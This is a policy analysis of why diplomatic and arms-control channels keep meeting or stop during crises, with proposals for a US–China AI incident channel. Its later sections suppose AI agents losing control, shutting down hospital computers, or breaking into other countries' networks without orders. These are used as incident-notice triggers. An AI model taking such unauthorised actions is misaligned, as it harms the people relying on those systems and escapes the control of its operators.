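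The contrast between India and Pakistan's exchange of nuclear lists and their river commission suggests the same thing, since only the commission matters much more to one side than the other. Yousaf (2026), in *Pakistan, India swap key lists after pulling back from brink*, reports that the two governments also exchanged lists of prisoners on the day they exchanged the nuclear lists, even as Islamabad complained about the rivers. Each country holds some of the other's citizens, so neither could stop exchanging prisoner lists without hurting its own people.

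However, a government may stop meeting even when it would lose something by doing so, because governments often accept a loss if they think the other side will lose more. Two days after the January 1980 meeting, Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, which hurt American farmers. Stopping the chemical weapons talks or launch notices would not have hurt Moscow more than Washington, but India could expect Pakistan to suffer more from the loss of the river commission.

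A navy's interest can also differ from its government's. After the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in September 1983, Winkler writes, its navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreck. The United States protested through the agreement, and the interference stopped. The 1984 review still took place, and Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet officers there very conciliatory. The next year the Soviet government cancelled the visit, although its navy presumably still valued the talks.

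Shared interest fails most clearly as an explanation in 2014, when the Pentagon suspended bilateral meetings even though both navies wanted to avoid collisions. Inferring from the suspension that Washington cared more about punishing Russia would make the explanation impossible to disprove. The table has a similar weakness. It describes the New START commission as useful to both sides in 2014 and mainly to the United States in 2022, but much of the evidence for that change comes from statements Russian officials made after deciding to stop. Brzezinski's memorandum is better evidence because it recorded the American interest at the time of the decision.

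### Habit

China has refused or suspended talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan so often that habit seems a natural explanation. *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026), a study of the Chinese military's foreign contacts from 2002 to 2025, describes military diplomacy as a tool of Chinese foreign policy. If officers meet for diplomatic purposes, refusing to meet is an obvious way to protest.

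However, habit does not predict what China will stop. Over arms sales to Taiwan, it refused the maritime meeting in 2007 and halted only the nuclear talks in 2024, but it announced no cancellation of military talks after the sales in December 2025. Chinese views of these channels are also mixed. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* says that Beijing sees some benefits in military hotlines, including safety, a better reputation and a way to signal its intentions.

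Like China, the United States has restricted military contacts, in its case with both China and Russia. Washington and Moscow have also swapped positions on whether to link arms control to other disputes. In February 1981 Carnes Lord, of the National Security Council staff, proposed linking strategic arms talks to Soviet conduct generally. That month the Soviet news agency TASS argued that tying every problem together would "allow none of them to be solved". Both papers are at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. By 2023 Moscow was linking arms control to the wider quarrel, while Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Washington would discuss strategic arms "irrespective of anything else going on in the world", according to Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia’s New START Suspension*.

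In both 1981 and 2023, the government that was unhappier with the existing agreement practised linkage, probably because it had less to lose. In 1981 that was the Reagan administration, which disliked the SALT agreements it had inherited, and in 2023 it was Russia, which was dissatisfied with New START. It is therefore hard to see linkage as a national habit.

In the US–China cases, contact between leaders explains the timing of recoveries better than habit does. CSIS's *Don't Blink* argues that leaders' communications set the course for the relationship and directly affect lower-level channels. The military talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, their defence ministers agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, The Watch reported. In July 2026 a senior Pentagon official received China's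 executive vice foreign minister as part of what Robson (2026) called a renewed effort to improve military communication.

A channel can keep meeting even when leaders do not. American and Soviet leaders held no summit between June 1979 and November 1985, but the Geneva commission kept meeting. A leaders' meeting also may not be enough to restart a channel quickly. Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, but the military talks stayed suspended for another year.

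### Objections to insulation

The three explanations concern why channels stop. Whether governments should try to keep them going is a separate question, and there are serious arguments against trying.

Chinese practice gives little support to the idea that governments may do something more dangerous if they can't suspend talks. The idea is plausible, because calling off a meeting is an easy and bloodless way to show anger. In August 2022 China suspended talks and also held large exercises around Taiwan. In October 2024 it held another exercise there while restoring military contacts with the United States (The Diplomat, 2024). We can't know whether the 2022 exercises would have been larger if the talks had continued.

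Governments also have many other cheap signals, such as the delayed visas and shortened navy review of 1980.

Suspending talks also does little harm at first. The harm comes later, if an accident happens when the two sides have not met for a year. Ng and Liu reported this worry in 2022 in *Higher risk of accidental clash as China suspends US defence dialogue*. No fatal clash occurred before the talks resumed, so it is hard to say how much the risk increased.

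Another objection is that delegates to a protected channel can spend years just reading out statements, as they did in much of the Geneva commission's work on Soviet compliance in the early 1980s. Some useful work still continued, including a 1982 review of the ABM Treaty that took five weeks, according to the communiqué of the Standing Consultative Commission (1982). A channel that keeps meeting is also available when a government needs it. Moscow got its special session in 1986, whereas Washington's 2023 request for an emergency session of the frozen New START commission did not produce one.

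The Reagan administration attended the sessions and was still deeply suspicious of Moscow, though an empty channel may make other governments complacent.

The most serious objection to continued talks is that they give cover to a party that is breaking the agreement. Lord wrote in his 1981 memorandum that arms control is bad if it becomes "a political symbol devoid of operational meaning". The Soviet Union kept attending the commission while it built the Krasnoyarsk radar, so attendance evidently did not restrain it.

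But attendance did not restrain the Americans either, since they were still taking part when they abandoned the SALT II limits. Stopping the talks can also make violations easier to hide, as the State Department found when it could not settle its doubts about Russia's warhead numbers. The objection is stronger when a government treats meeting as proof of good relations, because that gives it a reason to keep quiet about violations.

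Some Chinese scholars object on different grounds. According to the Jamestown Foundation, they fear that a way to calm crises could embolden an adversary to take more risks, and they doubt that hotlines reduce long-term mistrust. They seem right about mistrust, but their fear about risk-taking has less support in the naval record, since incidents fell after the 1972 agreement, although détente may have caused part of that. War on the Rocks reports that the United States and the Soviet Union also used their leaders' hotline dozens of times, and it quotes Caspar Weinberger, a critic of the Geneva commission, who in 1983 called the hotline "invaluable in major crises."

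Linking subjects can help as well as harm. When two governments want different things, they can sometimes trade one for the other, as the United States and China did over counternarcotics in 2023. Insulating every subject from the others would prevent such trades. The best solution is to insulate only the bodies that check existing agreements and leave governments free to bargain over new ones. But a government can blur that distinction by declaring an existing agreement open to renegotiation, as India did with the water treaty.

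### How much the cases can support

Fifteen episodes is a very small sample, and the episodes are not independent. The United States was a party to 12 of them, and several involve the same channel at different times. A government that has frozen a channel before knows how the other side responded, so later decisions may partly copy earlier ones.

The table also covers only cases that people have written about. Newspapers report cancelled meetings but seldom report ones that took place as planned, so the table probably overstates how often channels stop. But some bodies may have stopped meeting without anyone recording it.

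Many records are still secret, and a single released document could change how we read any of these cases. We know the delegates' instructions in only a few cases, so a session listed as having met could have involved no substantive discussion. Nobody outside the governments knows whether the Soviet navy argued against the 1985 cancellation, or what Russian officials said to one another before the Cairo session.

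It is also unclear how much the channels reduce danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) argued that without crisis channels, an accidental collision between American and Chinese forces was more likely to escalate. Thompson (2025), in *After the Parade*, wrote that the lack of sustained military talks made the arms competition between the two countries more dangerous. Both claims are reasonable, but no crisis has tested them. A channel may also reduce danger less if only one side sees value in it. Inquirer News' *The China-US military chill* quotes a November 2022 Pentagon report that found it unclear whether Chinese leaders accepted the value of crisis communications.

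### Conditions that help a channel last

The conditions below are ranked by a judgement of how well each one fits the differences between channels that kept meeting and channels that stopped during the same crisis. The gap between the top two and the rest is larger than the gaps among the rest.

1. Both governments lose something soon if the channel stops, and neither loses much more than the other. The launch notices after 2022 and the nuclear lists after 2025 support this, and the river commission supports it from the other direction. The navy review of 2014 counts against it.

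2. Neither government wants to escape or rewrite the underlying agreement. The New START commission lasted through Crimea while both sides valued the treaty, and the river commission stopped after India had begun to seek new terms. Against this, the Reagan administration disliked SALT II and still sent delegates to Geneva.

3. The leaders want stable relations and are in contact. The return of US–China military talks after the 2023 summit supports this, as does China's restraint in December 2025. The Geneva commission counts against it, because it met for years without a summit.

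4. The most important exchange has its own agreement, so that a government can suspend something else and leave it alone. The launch notices are the main support. But the river commission had a treaty of its own, and India stopped attending anyway.

5. A government can show displeasure without cancelling the meeting. The shortened navy reviews from 1980 to 1983 support this. In 1985 the same method provoked the Soviet government into cancelling.

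6. The agreement fixes a date and a duty to meet. This helped save the Moscow review in 1980, and a fixed date probably helps the nuclear lists. The New START commission had a stricter duty and still froze, and so did the river commission.

7. Officials can meet in a neutral country or need not travel at all. Geneva may have protected the commission in 1980, when Carter was cancelling visits to the Soviet Union. But the navy review went ahead in Moscow that year, and in 2022 Russia stayed away from Cairo.

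8. The sessions are private and technical. This helped the Geneva commission settle questions in the 1970s. It did not save the health and agriculture committees in 1980 or the New START commission in 2022, and the publicly announced nuclear lists have done without privacy altogether.

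## Designing a US–China AI channel to last through a Taiwan or trade crisis

The Geneva commission could keep meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan partly because Afghanistan lay outside its subject. American and Chinese officials can't separate AI from their main trade dispute in the same way. US chip controls are a trade measure, but they also affect which AI systems China can build, so a Chinese delegate who raises them at a meeting on AI safety is still largely on topic.

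Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also the chief American negotiator on both subjects. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* relays an Associated Press report that in November he was frustrated with the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China.

The overlap could also discourage honest reporting. If Chinese officials disclosed that a company had lost control of a powerful model, Washington might use the report to justify new chip controls.

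How much China still minds the controls is debatable. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Chinese authorities don't want to depend on American chips, because Washington could exploit the dependence, and that they would accept a temporary gap with Nvidia while local suppliers, mainly Huawei, catch up. If he is right, new controls give Beijing less reason to leave the AI talks than its protests suggest. But Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The American rules of 16 November threaten that supply, and losing it would hurt China whatever its long-term plans.

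Those rules were a mild test. Washington announced them three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account that The Straits Times reported. But China had only threatened countermeasures by then, so this is little evidence of what would happen once both sides were retaliating.

### What researchers have proposed

Soon after the first Geneva talks on AI, Ruhl (2024) argued in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* for a channel modeled on the US–Soviet hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. He chose these models because such measures would not immediately raise the question of chip controls. He acknowledged that China had ignored crisis lines, most recently over the 2023 balloon, but thought this was a reason to work harder on a shared habit of using them.

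Elmgren and Koh deal with suspension more directly in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, and published their provisional recommendations after the Beijing summit of May 2026. They say that existing US–China lines are too slow and lack AI expertise and agreed procedures, and that political disputes keep disrupting them. Civilian agencies would run their proposed line, which would be voluntary, carry only technical facts about incidents and stay in routine use between emergencies. These measures aim to prevent a suspension and would help less once one has begun.

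Before the September talks, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposed a standing body modelled on the 1998 maritime agreement. The body would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They argue that US–China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments see some value in attending. The maritime agreement's record only partly supports this, since China refused to meet under it in 2007 and 2022. Meetings resumed both times, so the agreement is perhaps a better model for recovering from a freeze than for avoiding one.

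*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also begins from failed talks. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety, to rate the chance of productive talks on 12 possible topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Both samples are tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap between them is a useful warning because the more pessimistic group had negotiated with Beijing. Kimmel recommends choosing topics on which US and Chinese interests coincide, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons.

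Other proposals are mostly about the agenda. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation, that leaves out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would start with how to test models for extreme risks.

Chinese researchers have made similar suggestions. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocal exchanges on safety incidents and model evaluation methods. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, called it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official conversation on AI, and urged them to move quickly.

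American writers disagree about what the talks should aim for. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls on the two governments to discuss slowing the most advanced AI development. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits, and notes that the Washington Naval Treaty also began with talks.

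### Meetings

The earlier cases suggest that shared interest matters more than procedure, so no rule will keep a government in a channel it has decided to leave. But rules can help when officials are undecided, as Pentagon officials were in 1980.

The September agreement set no dates beyond November. If the two governments scheduled two meetings each year in advance, the dialogue would be less likely to lapse through neglect, as it did after Biden left office. Officials also wouldn't have to argue for a meeting in the middle of a crisis. But a fixed date can fall at a bad moment and give a government something visible to cancel, so it would be better to avoid known deadlines such as the end of the trade truce in January.

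Either side should also have the right to convene a session within a set number of days. New START's 45 days would be far too slow if an AI agent were shutting down a hospital's computers. Two deadlines would work better, perhaps three days for a call between technical staff and 30 for a full session. Deadlines would help prevent indefinite postponement, because both governments would know when one had passed. The right to convene sessions would also be open to abuse. For example, Washington could demand a session every time it suspected a Chinese company of copying an American model, so Beijing would probably want a yearly limit on requests.

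Sending officials below political rank makes a cancellation less newsworthy and therefore less useful as a protest, but junior delegates can't settle much without asking their capitals. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation, and they point to the 2024 meeting in Geneva, which stalled. One compromise is to leave the routine sessions to technical staff and send senior officials once a year. Low rank is still weak protection, since China stopped the maritime meetings in 2022 even though the officers who attended were little known to the public.

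If sessions were unannounced, a government could keep talking while looking firm in public. But in early December outsiders could not tell whether the November exchange had taken place, and if sessions were secret, a freeze might go unnoticed for months. A leak would also be embarrassing, particularly just after a confrontation over Taiwan. The two governments could keep the dates private and publish the number of sessions at the end of each year.

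The two governments could easily agree on alternative venues by naming two other countries as backup hosts and allowing secure video calls, as their Board of Trade did for its first meeting. This would remove one excuse for delay and avoid a search for a new host like the one that preceded the Cairo session in 2022. The benefit is small, though, because Russia stayed away from Cairo even after a new host was found.

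### Notices and letters

The earlier cases best support incident notices that need no meeting, because Russia and the United States kept exchanging launch notices after New START's inspections and meetings had stopped. An AI notice could be a short form giving the time, the type of system, the networks affected, whether the system was still running and whom to call. Elmgren and Koh would confine notices to sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, which would exclude a slow decline in a model's performance.

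In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests a more specific trigger, an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. That would be easier to apply but would produce many more notices. He thinks a channel could stay useful in periods of tension, depending on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The main drawback of notices is that an honest description of an incident can show a rival where a system is weak.

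Triolo also says both countries first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is poor but would start building the channel now, because setup will take time and the risks are growing quickly. Their argument is more persuasive for the equipment and test messages than for the notices themselves. Staff can practise sending a form without company data, but a notice that leaves out what the company knows could mislead the other side.

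The US has modest capacity to test AI. Its main agency for doing so has an annual budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the Spanish version of their opinion article on the missing company data. China has broader powers over its companies, but it divides supervision among several ministries and has no equivalent specialised agency.

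Regular test messages would keep the operators in practice. If they exchanged one every week, a missing message would reveal a freeze within days. A government could also withhold the test as a protest, which would be less damaging than closing the line.

If a session is missed, the two sides would exchange written questions instead. Each would send its questions by the original date and have to reply within, say, a month. This would keep some information flowing and leave a record of who had stopped answering. But officials tend to be more guarded in writing than in conversation, and a government that refuses to meet may also refuse to answer written questions, as India did when Pakistan asked about the Chenab.

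### Export controls and attendance

Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already discuss them. This separation would protect the AI dialogue from a repeat of the 2024 Geneva meeting. But it would remove the subject China most wants to discuss from the dialogue, and Beijing could then decide that it was giving information and getting nothing it values in return. The separation would also be mainly formal while Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led both tracks.

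Banning all mention of chips in the AI channel may not be workable. If hackers found a flaw in a chip that both countries' data centres used, the channel would be the natural place to report it. It would be better to leave decisions about who may buy chips to the trade talks and let the AI channel deal with technical faults.

To answer the complaint that meeting after an offence rewards the other side, the two governments could agree on a one-sentence rule that attending a session implies no concession on Taiwan, trade or any other dispute. The rule would have almost no downside, but it would not silence critics in Congress or Chinese nationalists. More practically, it would let each delegation read a short protest at the opening and then go on to the agenda. The governments would have to limit the length of these statements, because long protests could fill the session.

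### Leaders, operators and the lack of obligations

Trump and Xi launched the dialogue themselves, which makes it prominent and therefore tempting to cancel. Leaders' support, which Kimmel calls "top-cover", can also protect talks, and contact between Biden and Xi brought the military talks back in 2023. But that support is not enough if nobody below the leaders has the authority to continue the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without capable agencies, an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Having launched the dialogue, the leaders would do best to leave the routine work to their agencies.

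Elmgren and Koh suggest that these agencies be the State Department and the government's AI testing centre on the American side, and the foreign ministry and the internet regulator on the Chinese side. They prefer civilian agencies because they think political disputes disrupt military institutions more easily. After the Pelosi visit, China stopped civilian channels as well as military ones, but it agreed to resume climate talks a year before military talks, which gives their view limited support.

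Operators also need permission to answer. China did not answer calls in 2001 and, according to Elmgren and Koh, had not answered the leaders' hotline after the Belgrade bombing either. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that Beijing suspended the telephone link between the two defence ministries in 2022, whereas Elmgren and Koh say that it was never formally suspended but became unusable in practice. If they are right, a rule against formal suspension would have made no difference. A requirement to acknowledge every message within an hour would better show whether anyone was answering.

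A channel without obligations is easier to set up because neither government has to accept limits. The most serious doubt is that it is also easier to abandon, since each side has little to lose. China lost very little when it gave up the 2024 nuclear talks.

Adding obligations could make things worse if Chinese officials saw them as the kind of trap Sullivan described. Making the exchange more useful might be safer. If each government received early warnings about flaws in open-source software that its banks and hospitals used, both would miss the warnings if they stopped. Kimmel's former officials thought this topic had a fair chance. But the same information could help either side attack unpatched computers, so the warnings might have to wait until a patch was available.

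### Three crises

The table gives rough judgements for three possible crises, on the assumption that the incident line is already working and that its staff do not also handle trade.

| Activity | Large Taiwan arms sale | Truce collapses, new chip controls | Blockade of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled AI sessions | May stop for months | Probably stop, or meet and settle nothing | Stop |
| Incident notices | Probably continue | Probably continue | Uncertain |
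| Trade consultations | Probably continue | Break off, then resume | Stop |
| Military meetings | At risk | Probably continue | Stop, though commanders may talk |

Suppose the president notifies Congress of an arms sale to Taiwan larger than the December 2025 package. China would protest at once and probably sanction the American manufacturers, as it did then. Beijing would next decide whether to stop any talks. The AI dialogue would be easy to stop because, as with the nuclear talks of 2024, no agreement requires the two sides to meet.

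The dialogue may also be more vulnerable in a crisis because of the political meaning China gives it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that Beijing seemed to treat the 2024 AI talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them as specialised risk management. China suspended the climate talks, among others, in 2022.

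If the AI dialogue were still part of the trade consultations, Beijing could not easily stop one without disrupting the other, and the trade truce survived the December 2025 arms sale to Taiwan. An approaching summit would also encourage restraint. The incident notices would probably continue even if the dialogue stopped, since withholding them would not stop an arms sale.

The US–China tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027. China has separately paused its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that pause ends on 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers need, so it could retaliate by letting the pause expire.

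If Washington enforced its November rules strictly and then added more, tariffs would probably rise on both sides and the trade consultations might break off. The AI dialogue's link to those consultations, which protected it in the first crisis, would then halt it, perhaps without anyone deciding to end it. If the two sides did meet, the session would probably resemble Geneva in 2024 and turn into an argument about chips.

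Military meetings would be more likely to survive a trade crisis, since they continued through the trade war of 2025. Incident notices could continue too, if neither the US Treasury nor China's Commerce Ministry ran the line. Any interruption might be fairly short, because both economies suffer when trade talks stop. The two countries reached a truce in the 2025 trade war by October.

China has so far been slow to escalate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at its Commerce Ministry, told the Hindustan Times after the November rules that Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted.

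If China announced a blockade of Taiwan, with its coastguard and navy turning back ships bound for the island, the United States would probably send warships and prepare sanctions, and scheduled meetings would stop within days. This time Washington might be the one to stop them, as it did with some of its meetings with Russia in 2014 and 2022. No administration would want to be seen discussing AI with Chinese officials while Taiwan ran short of fuel.

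Unofficial talks between experts might continue through a crisis. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says the institution's long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security has lasted through periods of tension because of mutual interest rather than trust. Participants in such talks can pass on ideas but can't make promises for their governments.

The American and Russian launch notices of 2022 are the best reason to expect that incident notices could survive a blockade. But the comparison is probably too hopeful, since American and Russian forces were not confronting each other directly in Ukraine. China has also used a military line when it wanted reassurance. Ruhl notes that the defence telephone link was reportedly used in 2020, when Chinese commanders feared an American attack and General Mark Milley told his counterpart that none was coming.

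An AI notice would also be harder to believe than a launch notice. Early-warning satellites and radar can show whether a missile is following the announced path. If an American AI agent broke into the computers of a Chinese port during a blockade, Washington could say that the agent had acted without orders, but Beijing would have no quick way to check. A government that really was attacking might send the same message. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. Elmgren and Koh would send incidents attributed to a state through other channels, but in the first hours nobody may know whether a state was responsible. Each government would have somewhat more reason to believe the other if they had spent several years exchanging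 notices about minor incidents and those notices had proved accurate.
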